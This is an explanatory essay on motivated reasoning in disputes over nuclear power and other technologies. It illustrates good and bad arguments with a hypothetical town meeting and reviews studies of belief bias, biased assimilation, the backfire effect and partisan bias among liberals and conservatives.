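# Motivated Reasoning on Both Sides of Technology Disputes: Judging Reasoning Apart from Conclusions

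## What is motivated reasoning, and how does good reasoning differ from a right conclusion?

In motivated reasoning, a wish to reach a particular conclusion steers a person's thinking, usually without the person noticing. Francis Bacon described the habit in 1620, complaining that people who have settled on an opinion neglect or explain away the cases against it, even when these outnumber the cases for it. People also tend to call someone else's argument good when they like its conclusion. As a result, in disputes over technologies such as nuclear power, fluoridated water, genetically modified food and artificial intelligence, each camp overlooks bad reasoning among its allies and good reasoning among its opponents.

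Suppose a coastal town has to decide whether to replace its old coal station with a nuclear plant, and four people speak at the public meeting.

| | Reasons well | Reasons badly |
|---|---|---|
| **Supports the plant** | Ada compares deaths per unit of electricity from coal and from nuclear power. She counts the worst accidents at the highest estimates she can find, and nuclear still comes out far lower. | Ben points out that the plant down the coast has run for eleven years without an accident. He concludes that the new one will be safe. |
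| **Opposes the plant** | Clara looks up the other reactors of this design and finds that most opened years late and far over budget. She works out that wind power with storage would close the coal station sooner. | Dev knows a woman who lived near a reactor and got cancer. He concludes that reactors give people cancer. |

Ben's mistake is to treat eleven years without a serious accident as strong evidence that a plant is safe. Even a dreadful plant, with a one in a hundred chance of a serious accident each year, would get through eleven years without one about nine times in ten (0.99^11 ≈ 0.90). Dev has one case and nothing to compare it with, since people who live nowhere near a reactor get cancer too.

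Suppose the plant would be good for the town. Then Ben is right, but his argument is no better than before. Clara reasoned well from a record that made a long delay likely, but she is wrong because the builders happened to finish on schedule. Suppose instead that geologists later find a fault under the site that no survey available to Ada could have shown. Then Dev is right by luck, and Ada is wrong even though she argued carefully.

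### Truth, support and reliability

Whether the plant would be good for the town depends on the rock under the site, the price of steel and what the town would build instead, not on what anyone says at the meeting. But a listener can often tell whether an argument supports its conclusion without knowing whether the conclusion is true.

Logicians have an exact version of this idea for deductive arguments. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines an argument as valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false, and as sound if it is valid and its premises are true. A valid argument can therefore have a false conclusion if one of its premises is false. For example, "Power stations that burn no fossil fuel produce no dangerous waste; nuclear stations burn no fossil fuel; so nuclear stations produce no dangerous waste"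 is valid, but its first premise and its conclusion are both false.

Bad reasoning can also reach a true conclusion, and this is easier to miss. The logic notes *Philosophy 112* give this example: some ducks are birds, no birds are mammals, so no ducks are mammals. Every line is true. But the premises cover only some ducks and don't rule out that others are mammals, so the conclusion is true "only by accident".

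People at planning meetings rarely make deductive arguments. Ada and Clara offer evidence that makes a conclusion more probable, and that evidence can be stronger or weaker. Unlike a sound deductive argument, this kind of reasoning can start from true premises, proceed carefully and still reach a false conclusion, as Ada's does if there is a fault under the site.

We can also ask how a person came to hold a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* traces one influential treatment of this question to Alvin Goldman's "What Is Justified Belief?" (1979). Goldman's view is called process reliabilism. In the simple form given by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it holds that a belief is justified if and only if a reliable process formed it. A reliable process, such as eyesight in good light, mostly produces true beliefs, while wishful thinking does not.

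The way a person reaches a belief can be worse than the argument they give for it. Imagine that Ada decided at fifteen that reactors were safe because her father worked at one, looked up the death rates at thirty, and would have kept her view whatever they had shown. This history doesn't weaken her argument at the meeting, but her route to the belief is bad because it would have led her there even if reactors were deadly. Conversely, a resident who can give no argument about reactors may still have a well-founded view if she got it by trusting a regulator with a long record of being right. Reliabilists still disagree about how to specify which process produced a belief. This matters in Ada's case because "reading safety statistics" and "believing what Dad believed" both describe how she got her view, and they are not equally reliable.

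Truth, support and reliability are connected. Reliable ways of reasoning usually lead to true conclusions, so someone who is repeatedly right probably reasons well. But that inference requires an independent check on who was right, and nobody has one yet in a live dispute. A supporter who marks Clara's argument down because they think the plant is obviously a good idea has assumed what she disputes. Strong evidence for the plant may be a reason to recheck her premises, but it cannot make a good inference from them bad.

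### The two neglected speakers

People at such a meeting readily notice allies who reason well and opponents who reason badly. Supporters of the plant are slower to notice Ben and Clara, and people who oppose it are slower to notice Dev and Ada.

This is common in the public argument over nuclear power. *Democracy and the Nuclear Stalemate*, a New Atlantis essay on why the same basic argument has run for fifty years, cites a *New Republic* writer who in 2017 blamed environmental destruction partly on Democrats' "irrational fear of nuclear power". In Scientific American's *Top 5 reasons why intelligent liberals don't like nuclear energy*, a nuclear supporter allows that environmentalists' opposition started with "some reasonable premises" but holds that it then mostly descended into irrational polemic. That account treats opponents like Clara as mostly a thing of the past. The charge of irrationality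 may well be fair to Dev and many people like him, but a supporter who has answered Dev is wrong to think he has answered the whole opposition.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and the dangers of AI, has described making the same mistake himself. In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalls that as a boy he saw scientists and engineers on one side, and theologians, threatened special interests and people afraid of what they could not understand on the other. Then in 1997 or 1998 he noticed his fellow enthusiasts "saying foolish things" about molecular nanotechnology, the idea of engineering matter molecule by molecule. They thought defending against its misuse would be easy, which he found absurd because humans could not even secure their computer networks.

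Yudkowsky had noticed someone on his own side reasoning as Ben does, but he still planned to develop AI as fast as possible. He only gave the plan a new reason, that AI had to arrive before nanotechnology did. This is one man's recollection a decade later, told as a lesson, so it is not much evidence about people in general. It does show that a person can catch an ally's bad argument and still not reexamine the conclusions that grew up alongside it. Yudkowsky also criticizes people who respond to a dispute by settling halfway between the two sides, and he is right about that much. Ben and Dev both reason badly about the town's reactor, but that doesn't make a compromise between their positions correct.

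### Kunda's account

Much of the later psychology takes its terms from Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), which defines motivation as any wish or preference about the outcome of a piece of reasoning. Someone with an accuracy goal wants to reach whichever conclusion is true, while someone with a directional goal wants to reach a particular one. On Kunda's account, both goals work by affecting which beliefs and methods a person brings to the problem. Accuracy goals favour the methods the person thinks most appropriate, and directional goals favour those most likely to produce the desired conclusion.

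Suppose Ben's firm hopes to pour the concrete for the plant. Without meaning to fool anybody, he asks himself whether the plant will be safe, and he remembers things that suggest it will, such as the eleven quiet years and the careful engineer he once met. Kunda suggests that his wish may only lead him to ask whether the plant will be safe rather than whether it will be dangerous, and that he then looks for confirming examples, as people ordinarily do.

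The same can happen with rules of inference. When a neighbour mentions six cases of leukaemia near another reactor, Ben replies, correctly, that six cases are too few to prove anything. He knows this rule about small samples but did not think of it when the small sample covered eleven years. Kunda describes a similar experiment by Ginossar and Trope, about a hit-and-run in which a witness said the car was green. People judging how likely this was usually ignore how common green cars are. Participants who were asked to answer as the lawyer for the company with the green cars took it into account. Kunda grants that these people may simply have thought harder.

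Popular accounts of motivated reasoning tend to leave out that people cannot believe whatever they like. They try to construct a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and when they cannot, they often accept the unwelcome conclusion. If the plant down the coast had melted down last spring, Ben would find it hard to justify the conclusion he wants. As it is, he has an "illusion of objectivity", a phrase Kunda takes from Pyszczynski and Greenberg. He has built a real justification, but he does not notice that he searched only part of what he knows, or that with a different wish he might have justified the opposite.

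Motivated reasoning therefore produces arguments that other people can inspect, and some of these arguments will be good. Wanting a conclusion to be true is part of how a person reaches it. Ada, whose father is a reactor engineer, may be as motivated as Ben.

Wanting the truth helps, within limits. In the studies Kunda reviews, people who expected to justify their judgements showed less of several common biases, but only if they knew this before they saw the evidence. In another study, the same expectation made people think harder and, as a result, give more weight to irrelevant information. Careful thought does not remove directional motivated reasoning either. Dan Kahan, who studies how people's group loyalties affect their views of risk, points out in Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?* that goals can steer slow, systematic analysis as well as gut reactions, and that expert scientists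 are sometimes prone to this too. He calls this humbling, but adds that motivated reasoning can lead us to see it only in people who disagree with us.

In the 1970s, critics objected that people's expectations were enough to explain the results, without their wishes playing any part. Someone who already expects reactors to be safe will find a reassuring report plausible whether or not he wants it to be true. Kunda thought the evidence had become too varied for expectations to explain all of it, but she called the case for her own mechanism, the biased search of memory, "by no means ironclad". *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) still lists as an open question how researchers can tell whether a measured bias comes from a motive or from something else.

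Some psychologists say that all reasoning is motivated, since accuracy is a motive too. Hutmacher and colleagues use the term only when a directional goal dominates. They treat accuracy goals and directional goals as separate, so a person can hold both strongly at once. Ben may sincerely want to know whether the plant is safe and also badly want it to be safe.

### Other biases, lying and ignorance

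Belief bias is the tendency to judge whether an argument is valid by whether its conclusion is believable. For example, "We should ban everything radioactive; bananas are radioactive; so we should ban bananas" is a valid argument. Someone who calls its logic faulty because nobody should ban bananas shows belief bias, and they can make this mistake without any emotional stake in the conclusion.

Myside bias is broader and includes seeking, producing or judging evidence in a way that favours one's existing opinion. Clara, asked for every consideration that bears on the plant, might list nine against it and one in favour. She could probably think of more in favour if pressed. Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, cites work by Perkins and colleagues in which people could produce reasons for the other side when explicitly asked. We can't tell from the list alone why it is lopsided. Clara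 may want to win, or her friends may have told her only those ten arguments. Psychologists speak of partisan bias when the opinion is political and people rate otherwise identical information higher because it suits their side. For example, a voter might think better of a safety report on hearing that its findings suit her party.

Psychologists use "confirmation bias" for a family of habits. Nickerson defines it roughly as unwitting selectivity in gathering and using evidence, and insists that it occurs even when people have no stake in the answer. The classic example is a task that Peter Wason devised in 1960, in which people saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to find the rule behind them. They probably had no reason to prefer one rule over another, yet they typically guessed something like "successive even numbers" and tested it with more triplets of the same kind, such as 8-10-12. If the real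 rule is "numbers increasing in size", all of those triplets fit it too, so the tests never reveal the mistake.

Lying is simpler than motivated reasoning. A press officer who knows that a leak reached the river but tells reporters it did not has reached the right conclusion and is hiding it. Lawyers do something similar when they deliberately build one-sided cases, but everyone in court knows that this is their job.

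Ignorance can look like bias. A resident may oppose a nuclear plant because she thinks its reactor can explode like an atomic bomb. An engineer explains that the fuel is not enriched enough for that, and she drops the objection. If she had immediately raised a new objection instead, a supporter of the plant might have suspected a directional goal, but not with much confidence, since she may have had several objections all along or good reasons to distrust the engineer.

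### Why technology disputes invite it

If people can believe what they want only as far as they can justify it, then how much room they have depends on the evidence. Serious reactor accidents are rare, and the harm from very small doses of radiation or of a chemical is hard to distinguish from the background. Where studies are few or conflict, a well-read person can make a respectable case for either side. In *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, a former cognitive bias researcher who now works on AI safety states as a general rule that bias has more influence where there is less direct evidence. The essay doesn't test this rule across subjects, but the rule fits Kunda's account.

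Motivated reasoning gets worse when predictions take a long time to check. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether a forecast was right, but a nuclear reactor takes years to build and decades to run, and its waste outlasts the people who argued over it. Kunda's review suggests that people reason more carefully when they expect to answer for their judgements, and few people who predict a technology's long-run effects expect to be held to account.

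Measurement also cannot settle some disagreements. Ada and Clara might accept all of each other's figures and still differ over how to weigh a small chance of disaster against the steady harm of burning coal, or over whether it is fair to leave waste to people not yet born. Because the town's official question sounds like one for engineers, people are tempted to argue a moral disagreement using accident rates and to find the other side's rates unconvincing.

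Identity also affects reasoning. Hutmacher and colleagues discuss a proposal by the psychologists Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding to separate "surface attitudes", such as an opinion on one policy, from the "attitude roots" beneath them, such as a political identity or a view of how society should work. Under this proposal, an argument about the plant may fail because it doesn't address the attitude root. However, roots and surface attitudes are only loosely linked. Some conservatives strongly favour climate policies, some liberals strongly oppose them, and a topic that divides parties in one country may hardly matter in another.

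*The association between personal interest and critical thinking* looks at people's motives in two disputes, one over the death penalty and one over the bridge that Italy has long planned across the Strait of Messina. The bridge dispute is rather like the town's. People whose interest lay in understanding the issue did better on critical thinking, and people whose interest lay in defending themselves did worse. These are associations, so they don't show whether the motive damaged the reasoning or weaker reasoners became more defensive. In another part of the same research, both very low and very high interest went with poorer reflection. That is a concern for public meetings, since the people who attend tend to be the ones who care most.

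## How do experiments show that people grade arguments by their conclusions?

Outside a laboratory, it is hard to prove that anyone grades an argument by its conclusion. A supporter of the town's nuclear plant may think Ada's case is stronger than Clara's because it is stronger. Psychologists can get around this problem with logic problems, where every argument has a correct grade whatever anyone thinks of its conclusion. They can also use a matched-information design, in which everyone judges the same material with only its conclusion or source switched. If people's grades then change, the quality of the material can't be the reason.

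### Cheap cigarettes

Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, gave 24 students at Plymouth Polytechnic in England four short passages in the style of current affairs articles. Each passage contained two premises, and the students had to assume that everything in it was true and say whether a given conclusion necessarily followed. These arguments, with two premises and a conclusion about how three categories overlap, are called syllogisms. The researchers gave similar problems to 64 and then 32 students in two further experiments. The table shows one argument of each kind, slightly shortened, and the percentage of students who accepted arguments of that kind.

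| Kind | Example | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | No cigarettes are cheap; some addictive things are cheap; so some addictive things are not cigarettes. | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Valid, unbelievable | No addictive things are cheap; some cigarettes are cheap; so some cigarettes are not addictive. | 46% | 62% | 53% |
| Invalid, believable | No addictive things are cheap; some cigarettes are cheap; so some addictive things are not cigarettes. | 92% | 66% | 67% |
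| Invalid, unbelievable | No cigarettes are cheap; some addictive things are cheap; so some cigarettes are not addictive. | 8% | 13% | 6% |

In the valid, unbelievable argument, if nothing addictive is cheap, then the cheap cigarettes can't be addictive, so some cigarettes are not addictive. This conclusion is hard to believe only because the first premise is false. The invalid, believable argument has the same premises, but its conclusion, that some addictive things are not cigarettes, doesn't follow from them. If the only addictive things were expensive cigarettes, both premises could be true, yet every addictive thing would be a cigarette.

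In the first experiment, students gave the right answer 92% of the time when logic and belief agreed, and 27% of the time when they conflicted. Logic still had some effect: in all three experiments, students accepted unbelievable conclusions far more often when the conclusions followed from the premises than when they did not.

Whether a conclusion was believable affected people's acceptance of invalid arguments more than valid ones. In the first experiment, the gap in acceptance between believable and unbelievable conclusions was 46 percentage points for valid arguments and 84 points for invalid ones. The second experiment (24 points against 53) and the third (38 against 61) showed the same pattern.

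One explanation is selective scrutiny: people accept conclusions they believe and check the logic only of those they don't. This fits the first experiment, where students accepted believable conclusions equally often whether or not they followed. But Evans and colleagues also recorded 48 students thinking aloud, and the recordings fit this explanation badly. If selective scrutiny explained the results, students should have turned to the premises much more often when the conclusion was unbelievable. The share of recordings that never mentioned a premise was 43% for believable conclusions and 38% for unbelievable ones. Even students who reasoned from the premises to the conclusion accepted the invalid, believable arguments 54% of the time. Stupple and Ball (2008), in *Belief-Logic Conflict Resolution in Syllogistic Reasoning*, later found that belief bias grew on more complex problems, which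 also counts against selective scrutiny.

In *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, Newstead, Pollard and colleagues (1992) call the main rival explanation misinterpreted necessity. On this account, people don't fully grasp that a conclusion has to follow from the premises, not just be consistent with them. The premises about cheap cigarettes don't rule out that some addictive things are not cigarettes, so a student who already believes this may answer yes. By contrast, a student who rejects a valid argument has to deny something that must be true if the premises are.

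The materials may also have contributed. The believable conclusions were rated near the top of a seven-point believability scale, while the unbelievable ones were rated only about a point below the middle, so belief may have pushed students harder towards accepting than towards rejecting. Evans and colleagues could not tell whether this imbalance or the misunderstanding about necessity was responsible.

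Misinterpreted necessity is easy to recognize in ordinary arguments. Ben's eleven quiet years are consistent with the new plant being safe, but someone who already thinks it will be safe can easily mistake this consistency for evidence.

### Two studies of the death penalty

The Plymouth students probably cared little whether some addictive things are not cigarettes. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, chose a question people did care about, whether the death penalty deters murder. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 48 with strong, consistent views, half for capital punishment and half against.

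Each student read two studies that the experimenters had invented. One found that the death penalty deters murder and the other found that it does not. The experimenters varied which result came from figures over time and which came from a comparison of neighbouring states. For each study, students first read a card with the result, then a longer account of the method with criticisms of it. After each, they rated how far their views had shifted, and after the longer account they also rated the study itself, on scales from −8 to 8.

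Supporters of capital punishment rated how well each study was conducted, giving 1.5 to the one that found deterrence and −1.6 to the other. Opponents gave them −2.1 and −0.3. They rated both studies below zero, but the one that contradicted their view clearly lower. Ratings of how convincing the studies were followed the same pattern. Lord and colleagues called this biased assimilation.

After reading both studies, supporters said they had moved 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty, and opponents said they had moved 1.7 points further against it. The same mixed evidence had apparently moved the two groups' views further apart, which Lord and colleagues called attitude polarization.

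The effect did not appear straight away. After seeing only the result cards, both groups reported moving in the direction of each result. Supporters, for example, said the study against deterrence had made them 0.7 points less favourable to the death penalty. Once they had read the details and the criticisms, they said the same study had made them 0.7 points more favourable. Students had little to object to until they read the longer account, which included objections.

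The claim of polarization rested on students' own reports of how much their views had changed, and the experiment had no control group. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) ran four studies of the effect and found substantial biased assimilation and self-reported polarization. But Guess and Coppock (2020) report in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* that no replication has found polarization when researchers compared attitudes measured before and after. It may still happen to some individuals. Kuhn and Lao (1996) concluded in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* that mixed evidence occasionally pushes people from a moderate position to an extreme one.

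Guess and Coppock repeated the original experiment online with 118 people, using the same format and questions. Supporters and opponents again favoured the study that agreed with their view, by margins much like those of the Stanford students, and again said that the evidence had pushed them further apart. But these 118 people were one group in a larger experiment that randomly assigned how many studies for and against deterrence each person read. Guess and Coppock could therefore compare groups that had read different evidence, which the 1979 design did not allow.

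The comparison showed no polarization. Among people who began with moderate views, each study that found deterrence raised belief in it by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, and each study that found none lowered it by about the same amount. People who began with extreme views also moved towards the evidence, though their shift was too small to distinguish from zero when the evidence favoured deterrence. People can evidently grade a study harshly and still learn from it. Later research strongly supports the 1979 experiment's finding of biased grading but not its finding of polarization.

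### Arguing back

In Lord and colleagues' version of selective scrutiny, as summarized by Edwards and Smith (1996), people tend to take arguments that suit their beliefs at face value and scrutinize the rest. Taber and Lodge (2006) looked for this scrutiny directly in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, with two experiments on affirmative action and gun control.

Participants read arguments on both sides and rated how strong they were. They rated arguments for their own side as stronger. They also spent longer on opposing arguments, using the time to argue back, while accepting arguments for their own side more or less as they stood. Taber and Lodge call this a disconfirmation bias. When participants could choose whose arguments to read, they tended to choose sources on their own side. These tendencies were strongest in people who started with the strongest views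 and in people who knew most about politics, because someone who knows a lot about gun control, for example, has more to argue back with.

People who spend extra time on an opponent's argument may find real flaws in it. Their mistake is not checking the arguments they agree with as closely. An opponent of the town's plant will probably spot the flaw in Ben's argument from the eleven quiet years. A supporter could spot it just as easily but has no reason to look.

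The recordings from Plymouth showed little sign of selective scrutiny, but the experiments on gun control and affirmative action showed a lot of it. Perhaps people scrutinize selectively only when they care about the answer, but this is a guess, because the tasks differed in other ways too. Arguments about gun control also have no agreed correct grade, so it is hard to tell how much of people's criticism of arguments whose conclusions they disliked was deserved.

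### Political syllogisms

Gampa, Wojcik and colleagues (2019), in *(Ideo)Logical Reasoning*, combined the two approaches by putting political conclusions into logic problems. This is the closest laboratory version of the error that Ben's and Clara's listeners make, because each argument has a correct grade and the participants disagree about the conclusion. Participants judged only whether the conclusion followed from the premises, so someone who thought a premise was false had no reason to mark the argument down.

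In the first study, visitors to a psychology website judged sixteen syllogisms, half of them valid. Half had conclusions that suit liberals, such as "Abortion is not murder", and half had conclusions that suit conservatives, such as "Tax increases harm the economy". In the second and third studies, participants evaluated four arguments in more everyday language. In one, a judge believes that people have the right to end the life of any living thing that is not a person. She also believes that a fetus is a person, and concludes that nobody has the right to end its life.

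The judge's argument is invalid. Her rule covers only living things that are not persons, so it leaves open whether people may ever end a person's life, for example in self-defence. A reader who opposes abortion will probably agree with the conclusion and may not notice the gap.

The results below are odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio is one set of odds divided by another. A ratio of 1 in the last column would mean that people's politics were unrelated to which side's valid and invalid arguments they misjudged.

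| Study | Participants | Task | Correct answers | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 924 volunteers from YourMorals.org | 16 formal syllogisms | 73% | 2.20 (1.99 to 2.43) |
| 2 | 1,489 volunteers from Project Implicit | Training with feedback, then 4 everyday arguments | 53% | 1.26 (1.11 to 1.45) |
| 3 | 1,109 liberals and conservatives from a nationally representative sample | 4 non-political arguments, then the same 4 political ones | 56% | 1.17 (1.04 to 1.33) |

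In the first study, the more conservative participants were, the more readily they accepted arguments with conservative conclusions compared with liberal ones (odds ratio 1.49). This political bias was about as strong for valid arguments as for invalid ones, unlike the belief bias in the Plymouth experiments. Validity mattered much more than politics, with the odds of accepting an argument about 8.6 times higher when it was valid. Gampa and colleagues describe the political effects as modest but persistent.

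Gampa and colleagues conclude that liberals were better than conservatives at identifying flawed arguments for conservative beliefs, and that conservatives were better at identifying flawed arguments for liberal ones. All three studies support the conclusion about liberals, but only the first supports the one about conservatives. In the other two, conservatives were no better than liberals at catching bad arguments for liberal conclusions. Participants in the third study did equally well on the non-political arguments whatever their politics, so a general difference in logical skill doesn't explain the errors. The researchers decline to say which side is more biased because the arguments were probably not equally divisive for the two sides.

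Later studies have found the same pattern. In *Ideological belief bias with political syllogisms* (Calvillo and colleagues, 2020), participants as a whole accepted more liberal conclusions than conservative ones, but conservatives did the reverse. *Political ideology and environmentalism impair logical reasoning* (Keller, Hazelaar and colleagues, 2023) reports four studies in which participants gave their politics in one session and judged syllogisms some days later, so that they would be less likely to connect the two. The syllogisms used nonsense words as links. One invalid argument was that all enrichments to the US are vefs, and all vefs are immigrants, so all immigrants enrich the US.

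The third of these studies had 439 participants, recruited to balance liberals and conservatives. Very liberal participants caught 52% of the invalid arguments for conservative conclusions and 40% of those for liberal ones, while very conservative participants caught 40% and 59%, respectively. This provides evidence about conservatives that was missing from the two later studies by Gampa and colleagues, although each of these extreme groups had only about 40 people. The gaps of 12 and 19 points are large enough to matter, but far smaller than the gaps of 53 to 84 points for invalid arguments at Plymouth.

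In the third study, Keller and colleagues also paid half the participants ten cents for each correct answer, enough to double their fee, but the bias persisted with or without the money. So people probably weren't just choosing answers to support their side. Money can make people try harder, but it can't help those who don't realize they have missed something. The fourth study, of 95 mostly young people in Germany, found a similar effect for environmentalism, and paying for correct answers again didn't help. This brings the finding a little closer to disputes over technology, though the sample was small and 88% female.

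### The backfire effect

If people mark down arguments that go against them, correcting a false belief might strengthen it. In 2010, political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that such weapons had been found there. This became known as the backfire effect, and popular writing on persuasion often treats it as the normal result of arguing with someone.

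Corrections rarely, if ever, backfire by strengthening the false belief they target. Wood and Porter (2019), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, ran five experiments with more than 10,100 people and tested corrections on 52 issues chosen because backfire seemed likely. None of the corrections backfired, and people generally accepted the facts even when these went against their politics.

Guess and Coppock also looked for backlash in opinions on gun control, the minimum wage and capital punishment. They split participants by party or ideology, by how extreme their views were and, for gun control, by how much they cared about the issue. Democrats who saw videos against raising the minimum wage lowered their preferred minimum wage by about $1.40 an hour. The only sign of backlash came from people who said gun control mattered little to them, a group in which the theory would not predict it, and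 the effect disappeared once Guess and Coppock corrected for the number of comparisons they had made.

Advocates have reason to show opponents evidence, despite what they may have read about the backfire effect. People who grade unwelcome evidence unfairly may learn less from it than they should, but their beliefs usually still shift toward what it supports. They may also accept a fact without changing their mind about the policy.

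### The limits of survey tasks

Most participants were students, website volunteers or people paid small sums to do online tasks. In the work by Gampa and colleagues, the odds ratio was smallest in the nationally representative sample. We can't tell whether this is because ordinary people are less partisan than visitors to a politics and morality website, because the wording was more conversational, or because the task was so hard. Participants in the second and third studies got 53% and 56% correct, little better than chance, and some may not have understood what it means for a conclusion to follow logically.

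Keller and colleagues had a related problem and excluded people who gave the same answer to every syllogism, 59 of the 498 who finished the third study. The remaining participants were still much better at recognizing valid arguments than invalid ones, even on neutral topics. This suggests that many tended to answer yes, which makes it harder to measure how often people really see a flaw.

The tasks also differ from the arguments people have about technology. A syllogism has a correct answer, but its premises are given, whereas people at the town meeting argue mostly about the premises. The studies of the death penalty and gun control used more realistic evidence, but a person with good grounds for their view might reasonably distrust a study that contradicts it. None of these experiments, including the ones with syllogisms, fully separates wanting a conclusion to be true from already believing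 it.

Participants also worked alone and answered to nobody. At the meeting, Clara can tell Ben's supporters what they have missed. That could make them more careful, or it could make them defend their view harder because the objection came from her.

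## Is one side more biased, and does intelligence protect anyone?

A supporter of the town's nuclear plant could accept all the experimental findings and still think the plant's opponents are more biased. American Democrats and Republicans each think this about the other party, and psychologists have tried to find out whether either is right.

### Pooling 51 experiments

In *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan*, Ditto, Liu and colleagues (2018) combined the results of many separate studies into one estimate, a method called meta-analysis. They searched more than 1,500 articles, chapters and dissertations for experiments that met four criteria.

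Each experiment had to use a matched-information design. This excluded Taber and Lodge's work on gun control and affirmative action, because the arguments for the two sides differed in more than their conclusions. Each experiment also had to measure participants' political leanings and include people from both the left and the right. Participants had to judge the material itself, for example by rating a study's method or approving a particular policy. An experiment that only asked for their general view of capital punishment afterwards didn't count, because two people who disagreed at the start can learn exactly as much from a study and still disagree. The participants had to be in the United States, since "liberal" and "conservative" are hard to define across countries.

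Forty-eight articles passed. Most had never compared liberals with conservatives, so Ditto and colleagues wrote to the researchers for the data. Ten articles dropped out because the data no longer existed or nobody replied. The rest contained 51 experiments with 18,815 participants. In 24 of them, the experimenters switched the content, as Lord and colleagues did with their two findings on the death penalty, and in the other 27 they switched the source. In one of these, from 2003, the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen showed Democrats and Republicans the same welfare policy and said that most members of one party in Congress supported it. Participants liked the policy better when the party was their own.

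Ditto and colleagues measured bias with a correlation, r. It is 0 if people rate material the same whether or not it suits their side, and 1 if their ratings depend only on whether it does. The average was .245 overall, .235 for liberals and .255 for conservatives.

If ratings follow a bell curve, an r of .245 means that about 64% of the time, a person judging material that suits their side will rate it higher than a person whose side it doesn't suit. With no bias, the figure would be 50%. The same rough conversion gives 63% for liberals and 65% for conservatives.

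Ditto and colleagues also averaged the within-experiment gaps between the two sides and got .009, with a 95% confidence interval from −.020 to .038. If one side is more biased in this way on average, the difference is tiny compared with the bias they share.

The average r of .245 is also much smaller than the .643, or about 88% on the scale above, found in the most famous example, the 1979 death penalty experiment. But all the participants in that experiment held strong views. Even .245 may be a little high, because journals may favour striking results. Published experiments averaged .266, and the nine unpublished ones only .139. The comparison between liberals and conservatives came out much the same in published and unpublished experiments.

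### Baron and Jost's objections

In *False Equivalence* (2019), the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Jost argued that the 51 experiments don't support this conclusion. Ditto, Clark and colleagues replied in the same journal issue with *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (2019).

Baron and Jost first objected to the choice of topics. They argued that researchers had designed the experiments to show that partisan bias exists, and so would naturally have picked issues on which both sides would probably show it. Averaging over such issues would make the two sides look equally biased even if they differ on others. Ditto and colleagues replied that a researcher who isn't comparing the two sides has no reason to rig the comparison. They added that the mostly liberal researchers in this field might just as easily have picked topics on which conservative bias was easier to see. They also argued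 that a fair test must give both sides the same stake in the answer, and that an equal stake needn't produce equal bias. For example, Democrats might judge a policy by what it does while Republicans judge it by who proposed it.

That last point answers the charge that the experiments could only have come out even, but it doesn't show that the topics are typical. Although the pool covers abortion, immigration, health care, taxes and a dozen other issues, Ditto and colleagues say they have no evidence that it represents all political topics, and they doubt that anyone could compile a list that does.

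Baron and Jost's second objection was that the experiments don't measure an irrational bias, because it is reasonable to judge new information partly by what one already believes. Psychologist Keith Stanovich's Quillette essay *The Bias That Divides Us* (2019) makes a similar point about scientists, who use what they know to decide whether surprising data are credible. Ditto and colleagues answered that this was why they had counted only judgements of the material itself. Prior beliefs can reasonably affect what a person believes after reading a study, but there are independent standards for judging how well it was run.

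Ditto and colleagues also gave examples of results that they thought no sensible prior could explain. In one experiment, people accepted an unclear mark on a ballot as a vote if it helped their own candidate and rejected it if it helped the other. This would certainly be irrational, but it is an odd example because the experiment's r in their own pooled data is only .041. Their other examples are better. People judged the same dirty campaign trick more harshly when the other party used it (r = .194), and thought the same filmed protest closer to illegal intimidation when they opposed its cause (r = .366).

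Ditto and colleagues also described results like these to 401 Americans, and over 90% called each of them bias. This helps show what people mean by the word, but it's weaker evidence that the pattern is irrational, since few of those people will have thought about when it is reasonable to let prior beliefs influence judgment.

The reply concedes that some experiments that switched the source may have measured sensible trust, since people who know little about a policy can reasonably rely on a party they trust. But the average effect was .251 where experimenters switched the source and .236 where they switched the content, so removing all the experiments that switched the source would barely change the result.

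The third objection concerned bias among psychologists themselves. Ditto and colleagues had suggested that a mostly liberal profession may notice conservative bias more easily than its own. Baron and Jost doubted that the research leans towards liberals and thought pressure to treat the two sides as equivalent was a greater danger. In reply, Ditto and colleagues cited evidence that liberal psychologists had rated a manuscript more highly when its results favoured a left-wing group, but acknowledged that some researchers may be more comfortable finding no difference. Both suspicions could be correct, but they give no reason to change the figures, which mostly come from researchers who were studying something else.

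### Where the two sides differ

Two sides can be equally biased on average even if one is much more biased than the other in individual experiments. These are some of the most lopsided experiments in the pool. A negative number means the group preferred material that suited the other side.

| Topic | Participants | Liberals' bias (r) | Conservatives' bias (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health care | 1,633 | .106 | .449 |
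| Zika virus | 1,391 | .026 | .208 |
| Gun control | 397 | .072 | .352 |
| Gun control | 156 | .270 | −.248 |
| Several social policies | 211 | .536 | −.201 |
| Abortion | 110 | .338 | −.203 |

The two experiments on gun control point in opposite directions, so the topic alone can't explain the differences. Some of the differences must be due to chance, especially in the smaller experiments. Ditto and colleagues estimated that, after accounting for chance, the true gap between the sides varies from about .175 in one direction to .175 in the other. They tested five features of the experiments, including the topic and the kind of participant. None explained the variation, but they compared only three to six experiments per topic.

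*Partisan or Principled?* (2025) also found uneven bias. Democrats and Republicans both tended to tolerate breaches of democratic norms more when the breaches helped their own party, but not always to the same degree, even when the political stakes looked identical.

Judging evidence is also only one step in forming a view, because people first choose what to read and later remember only some of it. Ditto and colleagues report that several studies found that conservatives seek out information that supports their views more than liberals do, several found no difference, and a few found the reverse.

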